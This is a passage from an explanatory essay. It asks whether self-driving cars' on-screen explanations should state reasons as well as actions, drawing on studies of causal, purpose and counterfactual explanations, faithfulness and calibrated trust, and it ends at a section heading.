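# Why explanations of self-driving decisions should state reasons, and how their structure is evaluated

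## What an explanation of a driving decision contains

An automated vehicle is one whose software does the driving for some or all of a trip, with or without human supervision. The people inside often feel a manoeuvre without seeing what prompted it, so many developers add a short message on a screen or through a loudspeaker. By 2017, minivans from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, had a display that showed "yielding to pedestrians" when the vehicle stopped at an intersection for someone about to cross (Fortune, 2017). More recently, Daws (2026), in *Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions*, reported on a system from MIT and the driverless-car company Motional that explains decisions in real time.

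Messages of this kind are called explanations, though some explain very little. "Stopping" tells passengers what the vehicle is doing, which they can usually feel. "Stopping for a pedestrian" also gives a reason. Whether the reason is worth adding is a separate question from how to check that it is true, but the two are easy to confuse, partly because studies use the same few words for different things.

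### One stop, six explanations

A driverless car stops before a pedestrian crossing without traffic lights. A pedestrian is waiting at the kerb. Just beyond the crossing, a van is double-parked in the traffic lane. The car's software could produce any of the following sentences to accompany the stop.

| Form | Sentence | Usual labels in studies |
|---|---|---|
| Action statement alone | "The car is stopping." | "what", "how", "description" |
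| Cause alone | "A pedestrian is waiting at the crossing." | "why" |
| Purpose alone | "To let the pedestrian cross." | "why" |
| Action plus cause | "The car is stopping because a pedestrian is waiting at the crossing." | "how + why", "what + why", "description + justification" |
| Action plus purpose | "The car is stopping to let the pedestrian cross." | the same labels as for action plus cause |
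| Counterfactual | "If no pedestrian had been waiting, the car would not have stopped." | "counterfactual", "contrastive" |

The action statement describes what the vehicle is doing, and the rationale explains why. A rationale has causal content if it names a prior event or condition, here the waiting pedestrian, and purpose content if it names the goal of the action, here letting that pedestrian cross. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, call causal content "mechanistic" and purpose content "teleological". They avoid the word "causal" because in everyday speech a cause can be any reason. They also keep a category for sentences that only redescribe the event, such as "the car stopped because it ground to a halt". That sentence contains "because" but gives no reason, so grammar alone is a poor guide to content.

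A counterfactual explanation states how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. The example in the table removes the pedestrian. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that the action can be changed instead, as in "if the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians". This version is close to purpose content because it names the bad consequence that stopping avoided.

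Suppose the car would have stopped even without the pedestrian, because the van left too little room to pass. Then "because a pedestrian is waiting" may still be a fair account of what triggered the braking, but "if no pedestrian had been waiting, the car would not have stopped" is false. "Because a van is blocking the lane" would sound just as sensible to a passenger looking through the windscreen. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reason actually produced the vehicle's action. A post-hoc rationalisation is a plausible reason that a person or a program supplies for an action without access to what produced it. Either "because" explanation could be a post-hoc rationalisation, and a passenger could not tell from the wording.

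Explanations also differ in structure, meaning which parts they have (agent, action, place, cause, purpose) and how the sentence arranges them. "The car is stopping before the crossing because a pedestrian is waiting" has an agent, an action, a place and a cause. "Pedestrian ahead, stopping" drops the agent and the place and puts the cause first.

### What studies mean by "how" and "why"

Papers use different names for the two parts of an explanation, the action and the reason for it. In *Why did my car just do that?*, a driving-simulator experiment with automatic braking, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) called "Car is braking" the "how" message and "Obstacle ahead" the "why" message. "How" is slightly misleading, since the message states the action and doesn't explain how the brakes or software work. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) calls the same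 part "what", and its example of a "why" is avoiding a collision with a merging vehicle. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) pair a "description" with an "explanation" or "justification". They also released BDD-X, a dataset of human-written driving explanations. *X-Blocks* (Zadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the common split as "action" and "justification".

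These labels do not separate causes, such as "Obstacle ahead", from purposes, such as avoiding a collision. Both count as "why", so a result showing that drivers do better with "why" information does not by itself show which kind of reason helped. Some real sentences are also hard to classify. In one pair from BDD-X, the car slows down "because it is about to merge with the busy highway". This reads like a cause, but it describes the car's own next manoeuvre, which is closer to a plan.

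### Who receives an explanation, and when

The content of an explanation depends largely on whether a human is supervising the car. In *Levels of Automation*, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a Level 2 system assists with both steering and speed while the human drives and monitors the road. At Level 3, the system handles all aspects of driving, but a driver must be available to take over on request. At Level 4, the system is fully responsible for driving within a limited service area, and the human is only a passenger. NHTSA also tells consumers that even the most automated car they can buy needs the driver's full attention, so private cars normally have a supervising driver, while driverless taxis normally carry only passengers.

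The car at the crossing is a Level 4 car, so nobody in it has to supervise the driving. A supervising driver could check "A pedestrian is waiting" against the road. A driver who saw nobody at the kerb might suspect a false detection, and one who saw a second person stepping out from behind the van might keep a foot on the brake. A passenger can do much less with the information. According to Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, passengers in a driverless service can state preferences and question an explanation, but they never have to resume driving in the next few seconds.

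Other recipients are not in the car. A remote operator, who helps a driverless car when it gets stuck, needs to know whether the car is waiting for the pedestrian, who will be gone in a moment, or for the van, which may not move for ten minutes. An investigator reads the explanation alongside the sensor logs after a collision or a complaint, to find out what the software had detected and when. Oversight is the ability of a supervising driver, remote operator, investigator or regulator to detect, correct or assign responsibility for the vehicle's errors, and passengers mostly have no part in it.

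An explanation can come before, during or after the action. Koo and colleagues call a message before the event "feedforward" and a message after it "feedback", and they argue that a driver needs feedforward to respond in time. Zadeh and colleagues note that explanations during an action or shortly before it are the most mentally demanding, and they recommend naming the most important cause instead of listing every contributing factor. That seems right for a driver who has only seconds to respond, but less obviously right for an investigator, who has more time and would want to know the other factors.

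A car can also give its passengers no message. In *When 2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) compared two voices with 41 people in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless car in virtual reality. One voice announced every event immediately. The other was selective and announced an event at once, 20 seconds later or not at all, depending on the event and on what the passenger was doing. The selective voice stayed silent when the car yielded to a pedestrian and the passenger was already watching the road. Participants rated this silence as much less of an interruption than an announcement (1.49 against 3.68 on a seven-point scale), but also as much less useful (2.39 against 4.71). They rated the two choices about equally appropriate.

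The loss of usefulness is a little surprising, given that the pedestrian was in plain view. Some participants' comments suggest why. One wrote that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". A passenger who can see the pedestrian still learns from the message that the car has detected the pedestrian too. All the participants were 30 or younger and most had no experience of automated vehicles, so the exact ratings may not apply to people who ride in such cars every week.

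### How software produces the text

The simplest method is to fill in a template. The planner, the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path and speed, may keep a record such as "action: yield; object: pedestrian; place: crossing", which a template turns into "Yielding to pedestrian at crossing". The wording is predictable and takes almost no computing time, but the sentence can include only what is recorded, so it can't mention the van if the record has no field for it. Waymo's "yielding to pedestrians" is the sort of message a template produces, and Google Design describes Waymo's interfaces as translating the car's data into visuals and updates for riders.

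A captioning model is a separate neural network that takes in the camera video and generates a sentence about it. Kim and colleagues built an early one for driving. Their controller network uses dashboard-camera images to predict the car's acceleration and change of course. A text generator then uses image features and those predictions to produce a description and a justification. In some versions, they tie the text generator's attention to the image regions the controller attends to, so that a sentence about a pedestrian is based on the part of the picture that could have affected the braking. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the training sentences are often an onlooker's rationalisations, because they come from people who watched videos of other people driving.

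A driving vision-language-action model is a neural network that combines the two jobs. It takes in camera images and outputs both text, such as reasoning, and a planned path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, argues that the reasoning should link evidence in the scene to a concrete driving decision, and that the model should then base the path on that decision. At the crossing, such a model might generate "pedestrian waiting at kerb, yield" and then a path that ends short of the crossing. Generating the text first does not guarantee that the path depends on it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also from NVIDIA, reviews 171 papers in this area and warns that text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

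NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model that anyone may download, is an example of what such systems now produce. According to NVIDIA, a component with 32 billion parameters interprets video from up to seven cameras, and a much smaller one converts its internal representation into a path. The model also generates a written "Chain-of-Causation" trace and, if a developer asks for it, a high-level action such as yield or stop. It can also label recorded clips with reasons. For that task, it receives by default the path that the car went on to take, so the reason comes after the action by design. On its page for the earlier Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA writes that the traces "explain why a vehicle makes specific decisions", while on the page for Alpamayo 2 Super it writes that they provide "insights into why", which is the safer description.

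NVIDIA offers these traces mainly to developers, who can use them to tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or path generation. Passengers may soon ride in cars that run the same family of software. Lambert (2026), in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*, reported that the ride-hailing company Bolt had chosen Alpamayo for at least 25,000 driverless taxis in Europe, starting with data collection in Madrid in 2027. An operator can run a reasoning model without showing passengers the text it produces.

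A car can also talk without being able to explain its driving. Waymo's Ojai vehicles carry Google's Gemini as a cabin assistant, but Android Authority reports that Gemini has no access to real-time driving data. If a passenger asked why the car had stopped at the crossing, Gemini could at best guess.

### Trust, calibrated trust and reliance

Developers and researchers often justify explanations by the trust they are supposed to build. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, whereas reliance is a behaviour. A supervising driver might report trust by rating the car as dependable on a questionnaire, and show reliance by reading a phone as the car nears the crossing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which covers AI-assisted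 decisions in general, also separates subjective perception from observable behaviour.

Trust and reliance often go together, but either can change without the other. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but don't have time to switch it on. Feng also separates the intention to delegate and the understanding of the system's limits, which a single rating tends to blur, and adds that a person may be happy to hand over the driving but not be in a fit state to take it back.

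People can trust a system too much as well as too little. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do and distrust when it falls short. Overtrust can lead to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust can lead to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

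Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability in each situation. Suppose the car detects pedestrians at an open kerb almost every time, but often misses people who step out from behind a van. A supervising driver with calibrated trust would relax a little at an open kerb and watch closely near a van. A driver who relaxed in both situations would probably score higher on a trust questionnaire but would be more dangerous.

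## Why saying what the car did is not enough

The argument for stating a rationale as well as an action has four premises:

1. People can often see or feel the action, so once it has begun, naming it tells them little.
2. The same stop can have several different reasons, and these call for different responses.
3. People cannot reliably work out the reason from the scene.
4. A stated reason is a claim that people can check against the scene and against what the car does next.

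If all four hold, a car that states only its actions leaves out the information that people lack and could act on. All four hold at the crossing, but each has exceptions.

### The stop itself is rarely news

Passengers already know that the car has stopped, a remote operator can see it on a screen, and an investigator can read it in the speed log, so none of them learns anything from the explanation "The car is stopping".

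In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviews research on how people explain things to each other and argues that "why" questions are contrastive. Someone who asks why the car stopped usually means "why did it stop rather than continue?" Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the person expected the foil. The person asking already knows the fact, so an action statement only repeats it and doesn't explain why the car didn't continue.

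An action statement adds information if passengers hear it before they feel the movement, as with "The car will stop at the crossing." It also helps when the movement is ambiguous, for example when the car slows and could be about to stop or just easing past the van. It helps people who can't feel the car move, too. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (Molaei, Robert and Banovic, 2025), 17 people watched videos filmed through a windscreen and questioned the "car" in a text chat, where a hidden researcher typed the answers. After one near-crash a participant asked, "Did you get hit?", which a passenger in a real car would rarely need to ask.

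### One stop, three responses

The car at the crossing might have stopped for the pedestrian, for the van, or because its software mistook a signpost for a person. Each of these reasons calls for a different response.

| Reason for the stop | Passenger | Remote operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian is waiting | Wait a few seconds | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| The van is blocking the lane | Consider getting out and walking | Find a route round the van | Ask whether the planner should have found one |
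| The software has detected a pedestrian who isn't there | Report it | Check the cameras and clear the car to proceed | Fix the false detection |

"The car is stopping" fits every row.

Real stops are at least as varied, even when a bystander could have described them all as a stopped vehicle in the way. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists incidents in which automated vehicles stopped and caused an obstruction, with a possible improvement for each. Some vehicles stopped for safety in bad weather and obstructed traffic, so the improvement is to choose better places to pull over. Another vehicle reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and blocked an emergency medical vehicle, and one improvement is a way for responders to communicate with the car. A food delivery vehicle blocked a fire truck, and the improvement is better interpretation of the scene.

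A reason only has to be specific enough for people to tell which response is appropriate. If the person at the kerb were a cyclist instead of a pedestrian, everyone in the table's first row would still respond the same way. Passengers in a driverless taxi can do little in response, so this premise matters more for the remote operator than for them.

Which reason is useful also depends on the foil. "A pedestrian is waiting" answers "why stop rather than continue?" but not "why stop for this pedestrian when the car drove past the last one?", because a pedestrian was waiting both times. A participant in *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2024) asked a question of the second kind, "Why did the vehicle stop for someone else and not for me?" Miller acknowledges that people often leave the foil unstated and that software may have to infer it. Software that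 shows a message unprompted has to guess the foil, and "rather than continue" is probably the safest guess for a stop.

### Guessing the reason from the scene

Sometimes the cause of a car's action is out of view. One clip that Molaei and colleagues used shows a car suddenly moving into the centre lane. It moved because a vehicle was close behind, which a viewer looking forward through the windscreen couldn't see.

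At the crossing, a passenger can see two possible causes for what the car did. Miller reports that people pick one or two causes out of many and that cognitive biases influence the choice. The double-parked van is the most unusual thing in the scene, so the passenger might well blame it even if the car had plenty of room to pass.

The cause of a self-driving car's action may not be on the road at all, and even a trained safety driver can misidentify it. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) describes a safety driver who blamed a traffic cone for a test car's repeated stops, but the car stopped in the same place after the cone was gone. People outside the car have less information. Pedestrians in *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* tended to assume that a car that failed to stop had not recognised them. A car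 can also fail to stop because it detected a pedestrian but wrongly predicted that they would wait.

None of these studies measured how often people guess wrong. With one pedestrian, no van and working software, most passengers would surely guess right. But they can't tell from their seats when the software is not working, and a confident wrong guess feels the same as a right one.

### A stated reason can turn out to be false

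A passenger who feels the brakes doesn't need to check the statement "The car is stopping". If the stated reason is "A pedestrian is waiting", it could be false, and the passenger can check it by looking at the kerb. The car should also pull away once the pedestrian has crossed. If it doesn't, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

Some people make such checks without being asked. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), where the explanations reflected errors in the car's perception, one participant said the vehicle "had difficulty giving the correct reason for stopping/going". An explanation can also give the wrong reason for the right action, a case that *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* tested.

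Looking at the kerb does not test whether an explanation is faithful, since a pedestrian may be there even if the car stopped for the van. If the explanation is "A pedestrian is waiting" and the kerb is empty, it is false about the street but may correctly describe what the software detected. In that case, it would reveal a fault that a supervising driver could not have seen from the braking alone.

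All this assumes that somebody is looking. A passenger who is watching a film can't check anything, and will probably just believe the message.

### What people need the reason for

The four premises support some uses of a rationale better than others. Prediction is the most straightforward. "The car is stopping" gives no hint of when the car will move again, whereas naming the pedestrian or the van does. Miller cites the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people look for explanations partly to build a stable model they can use for prediction and control.

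Omeiza's doctoral thesis, *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2022), tested several of these uses. Omeiza argues that explanations should be intelligible to the people who receive them and attribute causes, to foster confidence and trust. In one experiment, 101 people in the UK studied 24 driving scenarios as sequences of still pictures. Each person saw only one type of caption: "why", "why not", "what if" or "what". The "what" captions were meant to state the action without reasons.

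Participants then took a 30-question quiz on scenarios without captions. Ten questions asked who had or hadn't broken a road rule, which Omeiza calls accountability. Ten asked what the car would do next, and ten asked which of four statements best fitted the situation.

The "why not" group averaged 20.2 correct answers, the "why" group 17.8, the "what" group 16.1 and the "what if" group 15.5. The "why not" group did reliably better overall than the "what" group, but the "why" group did not. The "why not" group also beat the other three on the prediction and rule-breaking questions. The "why" group scored highest on the questions about the situation, but its lead was reliable only over the "what if" group.

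This fits Miller's account rather well, since a "why not" caption names the foil and explains why it didn't happen. But the captions also differed in other ways. Omeiza's sample "what" caption, "We stopped to avoid a collision with the green vehicle", states a purpose. If other "what" captions did the same, the experiment understates the value of reasons. Conversely, the "why not" captions for near-misses and collisions stated the road rule that applied, which must have helped participants answer questions about who had broken it. The prediction result seems the more trustworthy of the two, but even it supports only contrastive reasons, not "why" information in general.

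In a second study, Molaei and colleagues showed 83 people videos of crashes and near-crashes. Some saw only the videos, some also read an account of what the car had done and why, some could ask questions, and some had both the account and the chance to ask questions. People with both understood the car's decisions better than those who saw only the videos or could only ask questions. Because the account included both the action and the reason for it, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the reason.

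Contesting a decision depends even more directly on the reason. A passenger told only that the car is stopping has nothing to dispute, but one told that it is stopping "because a pedestrian is waiting" can point to an empty kerb. The first study by Molaei and colleagues collected over 300 questions, and 18.5% of them challenged what the car had done. One participant asked, "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?" Many others had little to do with the reason for a particular manoeuvre, including 23.3% about what such cars can do and how they work, and 15.5% about the car's status and surroundings, such as the speed limit.

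Miller warns that when a designer wants an explanation to generate trust, a convincing reason may work better than the true one. Miller also distinguishes explaining how a system reached a decision from justifying it, which means arguing that the decision was good. A passenger given a persuasive justification may contest a reason that had nothing to do with why the car stopped, or may not contest the decision at all.

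Reasons are needed most for accountability, which is also where a sentence on a screen is least useful. Omeiza discusses the "Molly problem", a hypothetical case from the International Telecommunication Union in which an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, and there are no eyewitnesses. The statement "The vehicle braked" would settle almost nothing, because investigators would need to know what the vehicle had detected and which rules it had acted on. A post-hoc rationalisation could mislead them, so Omeiza says that explanations can help investigators when they are comprehensive and somebody can guarantee that they are correct and faithful. The "why not" group did well on quiz questions about who broke a rule, but those questions are much easier than this, so the group's success is little evidence about real investigations.

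### Objections

**Many reasons are obvious.** The best evidence for this objection is *To Explain or Not to Explain* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers asked 18 people, most of them college students, to watch 38 short driving clips and imagine being passengers. To choose the clips, they grouped a dataset of 1,103 clips by their written explanations and took a representative clip from each group. Participants watched each clip without an explanation, then rated from 1 to 10 how necessary one was.

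Average ratings ranged from 2.27 to 8.22 across clips. Near-crashes had the strongest association with a need for explanation (a correlation of 0.18), followed by merging or changing lanes (0.12), slowing down (0.11) and parking (0.10). The correlations for pedestrians (0.02) and stop signs (0.01) were close to zero. The running example fits these results poorly, because stopping for a pedestrian seems to be a fairly ordinary event that people don't especially want explained.

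Shen and colleagues suspect that the need for an explanation depends on surprise rather than on braking itself, although they leave this for future work. Their suspicion agrees with Miller's finding that people tend to ask about events they consider abnormal. Molaei and colleagues' participants likewise had few or no questions about uneventful clips.

However, a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ratings, so even "near-crash" is a poor guide to what a given person wants. Participants also disagreed a lot, with an average standard deviation of 2.97 on the ten-point scale. They agreed most about a clip of a car braking suddenly (2.11) and least about one of a car gradually speeding up (3.41). Drivers whom Shen and colleagues classed as aggressive gave ratings 18% lower on average than those they classed as cautious.

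One response is to explain selectively. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model receives the passenger's latest request, the current manoeuvre and a summary of the surroundings. It is instructed to trigger an explanation only if the manoeuvre clearly conflicts with the request, or delays it, for a clear safety reason. The request in effect serves as the foil. A passenger who had asked the car to hurry would be told why it stopped at the crossing, but one who had asked for a comfortable ride would not, provided the car braked gently.

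Explaining only surprising actions works well when the software has interpreted the scene correctly. But if the car stopped gently for a pedestrian who wasn't there, the same rule could classify the stop as ordinary and leave the passenger at an empty crossing without an explanation. The system has to predict what will surprise the passenger, which is not always what the software classifies as unusual.

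Extra words take up passengers' attention. In the virtual-reality study by Hamid and colleagues, participants who were watching a video on a phone rated an announcement about a mild slowdown at 4.39 out of 7 for interruption, against 2.20 when the car stayed silent. One participant wrote, "I do not need narration for things that are already obvious from the windshield." People who had trusted automated vehicles more before the study were more likely to find silence appropriate. But an immediate announcement about an emergency vehicle scored only 1.90 for interruption, even though participants were using their phones on and off at the time.

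So the objection applies to any message about a minor event, whatever the message contains. Replacing "The car is stopping" with "A pedestrian is waiting" doesn't make the message longer, since both are four words. The harder problem is that a short message has room for only one cause. At the crossing, a four-word message can mention the pedestrian or the van, but not both, and Zadeh and colleagues note that current models often have trouble separating the dominant cause from the rest of the scene.

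**One objection is that a reason without the action leaves the car's next move unclear.** This is true of messages that come before the action. If a supervising driver hears "A pedestrian is waiting" fifty metres from the crossing, the car might be about to stop, slow down or drive past, and the driver needs to know which. In the simulator experiment by Koo and colleagues, people drove most safely when they heard both the action and the reason, though they also had more negative feelings.

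Not every message necessarily needs both an action and a reason. Shen and colleagues also asked participants to rank four formats for each clip: the action alone or with a reason, each in the first person ("I'll slow down") or the third. No format was the favourite overall. Participants had a reliable preference in only 16 of the 38 clips, and Shen and colleagues found nothing those 16 had in common.

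## Causes and purposes as two kinds of reason

The message formats that Shen and colleagues compared differed in whether they gave a reason, but not in which kind of reason. The difference between a cause ("because a pedestrian is waiting") and a purpose ("to let the pedestrian cross") matters when something unusual happens, though the two seem interchangeable for an ordinary stop. A purpose usually commits the speaker to more than a cause does.

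### Tests for the four kinds of content

Gyevnar and colleagues call causes, purposes, counterfactuals and mere descriptions the four "explanatory modes". Wording alone doesn't settle which mode a sentence belongs to, so tests of meaning are more reliable:

- A description fits every possible reason for the action. "The car drew up at the crossing and stood there for eight seconds" is true whether the car stopped for the pedestrian or for the van.
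- A cause must be in place before the action. If the pedestrian reached the kerb only after the car had braked, "because a pedestrian was waiting" is false.
- A purpose can be true even if the car never achieves it. If the pedestrian takes a phone call and walks away, the car still stopped to let the pedestrian cross.
- A counterfactual describes something that did not happen, such as the car driving on or the kerb being empty.

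Gyevnar and colleagues count "waiting for pedestrians to cross" as a purpose, but the phrase could also simply report timing, as when someone waits for the rain to stop. "The car waited until the pedestrians had crossed" gives only the timing, while "The car waited so that the pedestrians could cross" makes the purpose explicit. Most listeners probably take the original phrase both ways at once.

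Because of this ambiguity, they probably overestimated how often people mention goals. They asked people simply to describe what a car did, and found words that suggest a goal in 138 of the 361 descriptions (38%). They concluded that people naturally think in terms of intentions even when they are only describing. But by far the most common phrase on their list was "wait to", with 78 occurrences, against 26 each for "allow to" and "to let". The list also included "need to" and "have to", which can express necessity instead of a goal. Any automatic detection that relies on keywords will have the same problem.

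"Stopping for a pedestrian" is ambiguous too, because "for" can mean "because of" or "for the benefit of". "Stopping to obey the law" is also ambiguous. The law was in force before the car arrived, so it looks like a cause, but obeying it is a goal.

### Why only some counterfactuals imply a purpose

According to the counterfactual theory of causation, one event caused another if, roughly, the second would not have happened without the first. By this standard, "If no pedestrian had been there, the car would not have stopped" identifies the pedestrian's presence as a cause of the stop, but it does not state the purpose of the stop.

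Suppose the car is a driverless taxi that has misidentified the pedestrian as its next passenger. "A pedestrian is waiting" is still true, and so is "if no pedestrian had been there, the car would not have stopped". Only a statement of purpose, that the car stopped to pick somebody up, distinguishes this stop from an ordinary yield. The car may wait for several minutes and unlock its doors, and a pedestrian who crosses in front of it is wrongly assuming that it stopped to let them cross.

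"If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrian" implies a purpose only because almost everybody wants to avoid the consequence. "If the car had not stopped, it would have reached the station two minutes earlier" has the same grammar, but nobody would take the delay for the purpose of the stop. The sentence states only a consequence, and the listener has to infer the purpose. A careless or dishonest explainer could therefore mislead by citing a collision that the stop prevented but that played no part in the decision to brake. The collision version may also overstate the danger in the running example, where the pedestrian is still at the kerb and would probably just have had to wait.

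### The intentional stance

Researchers who expect people to like purpose explanations usually draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several "stances", or strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance towards the car predicts its behaviour from its mass, its brakes and the friction of the road. Taking the design stance is quicker, because one assumes that the car will work as its makers planned, so a car built to yield at crossings will yield at this one. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the car as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will stop because it "wants" to reach the station without hitting anybody and "believes" that somebody is about to cross.

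One of Dennett's examples was a chess computer. An opponent cannot trace its circuits during a game, but can predict a good deal by assuming that it will choose sensible moves. Dennett judged the stance by whether such predictions succeed, so a person can use it on a car without first deciding whether the car has a mind.

A purpose explanation doesn't have to involve the intentional stance. In *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld use the example of an alarm clock, which people explain by its function. It beeps to wake its owner, though nobody thinks the clock cares whether the owner wakes. "The car is stopping to let the pedestrian cross" can likewise be read as a statement of what the yielding function is for, but "The car wants to let the pedestrian cross" is harder to read that way.

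### Goals as robust causes

Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld explain that a purpose is shorthand for an earlier cause. For example, a professor who gives a surprise quiz to teach the class a lesson already wanted to teach them one and believed that a quiz would do it. Saying that a car stopped to let a pedestrian cross can seem to put the cause after its effect, since the pedestrian crosses only once the car has stopped. The earlier cause is whatever in the planner or its training made stopping rank above driving on when somebody was waiting.

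They also describe an experiment by Lombrozo and the psychologist Susan Carey on when adults accept an explanation that cites a function. People accepted such an explanation only if they also agreed that the thing would probably lack the feature if the feature did not serve that function. For the crossing, this suggests asking whether the car would have stopped if stopping had not let anybody cross. If it would have stopped for the van anyway, letting the pedestrian cross was a side effect.

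Goals are useful in explanations mainly because they hold when circumstances change. *Causal–explanatory pluralism* (Lombrozo, 2010) illustrates this with an example from William James. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, and if a card is in the way they press against it. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly, but if there is a wall between them he climbs it. His route varies but the outcome stays the same, which psychologists call equifinality. Anyone who knows Romeo's goal can therefore predict where he will end up without knowing how he will get there.

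At the crossing, the cause "a pedestrian is waiting" supports the prediction that the car will stop again when another pedestrian waits. The purpose "to let the pedestrian cross safely" supports more predictions: the car should brake earlier on a wet road, keep waiting if a second person steps out from behind the van, and go if the pedestrian waves it on, even though the pedestrian is still waiting at the kerb.

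Explaining a car's behavior by its purpose commits the speaker to more than citing a cause does, because it assumes that the car pursues the goal flexibly. A car that brakes by a fixed rule whenever its detector registers a person is more like the iron filings, and may stay stopped for a pedestrian who is waving it through. A purpose explanation of that car's braking would sound right in ordinary cases but mislead people in the unusual cases where it seemed most useful.

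It is less clear whether thinking about goals changes how people judge causes. Lombrozo gave 64 people one of two stories with the same structure. In one, Alice throws a juggling ball at a stereo's "on" button, Bob starts to pull out the power cord, and Carol steps on the cord to stop him. The music depends on both women, but only Alice's ball touches the stereo. When both women acted deliberately, participants rated them about equally as causes. When both acted by accident, participants rated Alice higher than Carol. Lombrozo concluded that people who think in terms of goals pay less attention to the physical chain of events.

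*Revisiting Causal Pluralism* reports two larger, preregistered experiments, with 400 and 450 people, that contradict this account. Deliberate actions got higher causal ratings than accidental ones in both roles, and participants interpreted Carol's kind of contribution as part of a process too. These results don't affect the logical point about Romeo, but they weaken the evidence that goal language makes people reason differently about causes.

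People tend to overestimate how well they understand devices such as helicopters and flush toilets. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld report one proposed reason, which is that people mistake knowing what something does for knowing how it does it. Passengers who often read "stopping to let the pedestrian cross" could likewise come to feel that they understand the car without learning whether it can detect somebody behind a van. This misunderstanding is more dangerous with a car than with a toilet because a supervising driver needs to know where the car's detection fails.

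### How people explain cars and rate the explanations

Gyevnar and colleagues carried out the most direct test of whether people prefer purposes in explanations of a car's behaviour. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, each with one blue car whose behaviour needed explaining. In some, the car saves time, for example by overtaking a slow vehicle that is probably looking for a parking space. In others, it drives cautiously, for example by braking when a ball rolls out from behind a truck, before a child appears.

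In the first study, 54 people in the United States each watched seven of the animations, learned where the blue car was heading and typed answers to four prompts:

- The descriptive prompt asked them to describe the car's actions.
- The purpose prompt asked why the car "took these actions over different actions" on the way to its goal.
- The cause prompt asked how the car "was influenced in the scenario" to act as it did.
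- The counterfactual prompt asked for changes to the scene that would make the car act differently, and added that the new actions need not be the best ones.

Removing unusable answers such as "I don't know" left 1,347 responses. The researchers set aside the 361 descriptions because the descriptive prompt had not asked for causes. A second group of 382 people rated the other 986, after a short lesson on the kinds of explanation and questions they had to answer about it. Each person watched one animation and rated 13 explanations of it, so every explanation got five to seven ratings. The explanations and ratings form a public dataset called Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions (HEADD).

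The raters scored each explanation on three five-point scales for how much it concerned: the car's goals, desires or intentions; other road users; and road layout or traffic laws. They also counted the causes it mentioned and marked whether it was contrastive, the study's everyday word for counterfactual. They then rated whether it was satisfying, complete and detailed enough. These three ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them into one quality score. The raters separately judged whether the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the car, which is closer to calibrated trust than to trust itself.

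One animation resembles the running example. The blue car slows down as it approaches a right turn because a building blocks its view. After turning, it detects two pedestrians at a crossing and stops for them. The table gives nine of the explanations people wrote. Those without quotation marks are shortened.

| Prompt | Explanation | Quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians" | 4.80 |
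| Purpose | "This was the logical way to stay on the main road." | 3.33 |
| Purpose | "It just followed the directions." | 2.06 |
| Cause | Two waiting pedestrians made the car stop and let them cross, and it also had to slow for a sharp turn. | 4.78 |
| Cause | Road markings showed that the car had to turn right to stay on its road. | 3.40 |
| Cause | "It was influenced a bit by the zebra crossing." | 2.00 |
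| Counterfactual | With no pedestrians, the car could have sped up at once instead of stopping. | 4.33 |
| Counterfactual | The car could have gone faster and not waited, but might have caused an accident. | 3.00 |
| Counterfactual | "The car could have just kept going maybe hitting the people walking." | 2.13 |

The explanations differ far more within each prompt than between prompts. The best are specific and mention the pedestrians, whereas the worst are vague or barely explain anything. The best answer to the cause prompt also gives a purpose, which was to let the pedestrians cross. Raters judged that 719 of the 986 explanations (73%) combined at least two modes.

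The counterfactuals in the table don't quite fit the theory. The highest-rated one removes the pedestrians and implies no purpose. The lowest-rated one has the car drive on and perhaps hit people, a form that should suggest a purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues picked these sentences to show a range of ratings, so the examples can't settle whether the theory is right, but they do show that implying a purpose is not enough to make an explanation good.

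### How far the preference for purpose holds up

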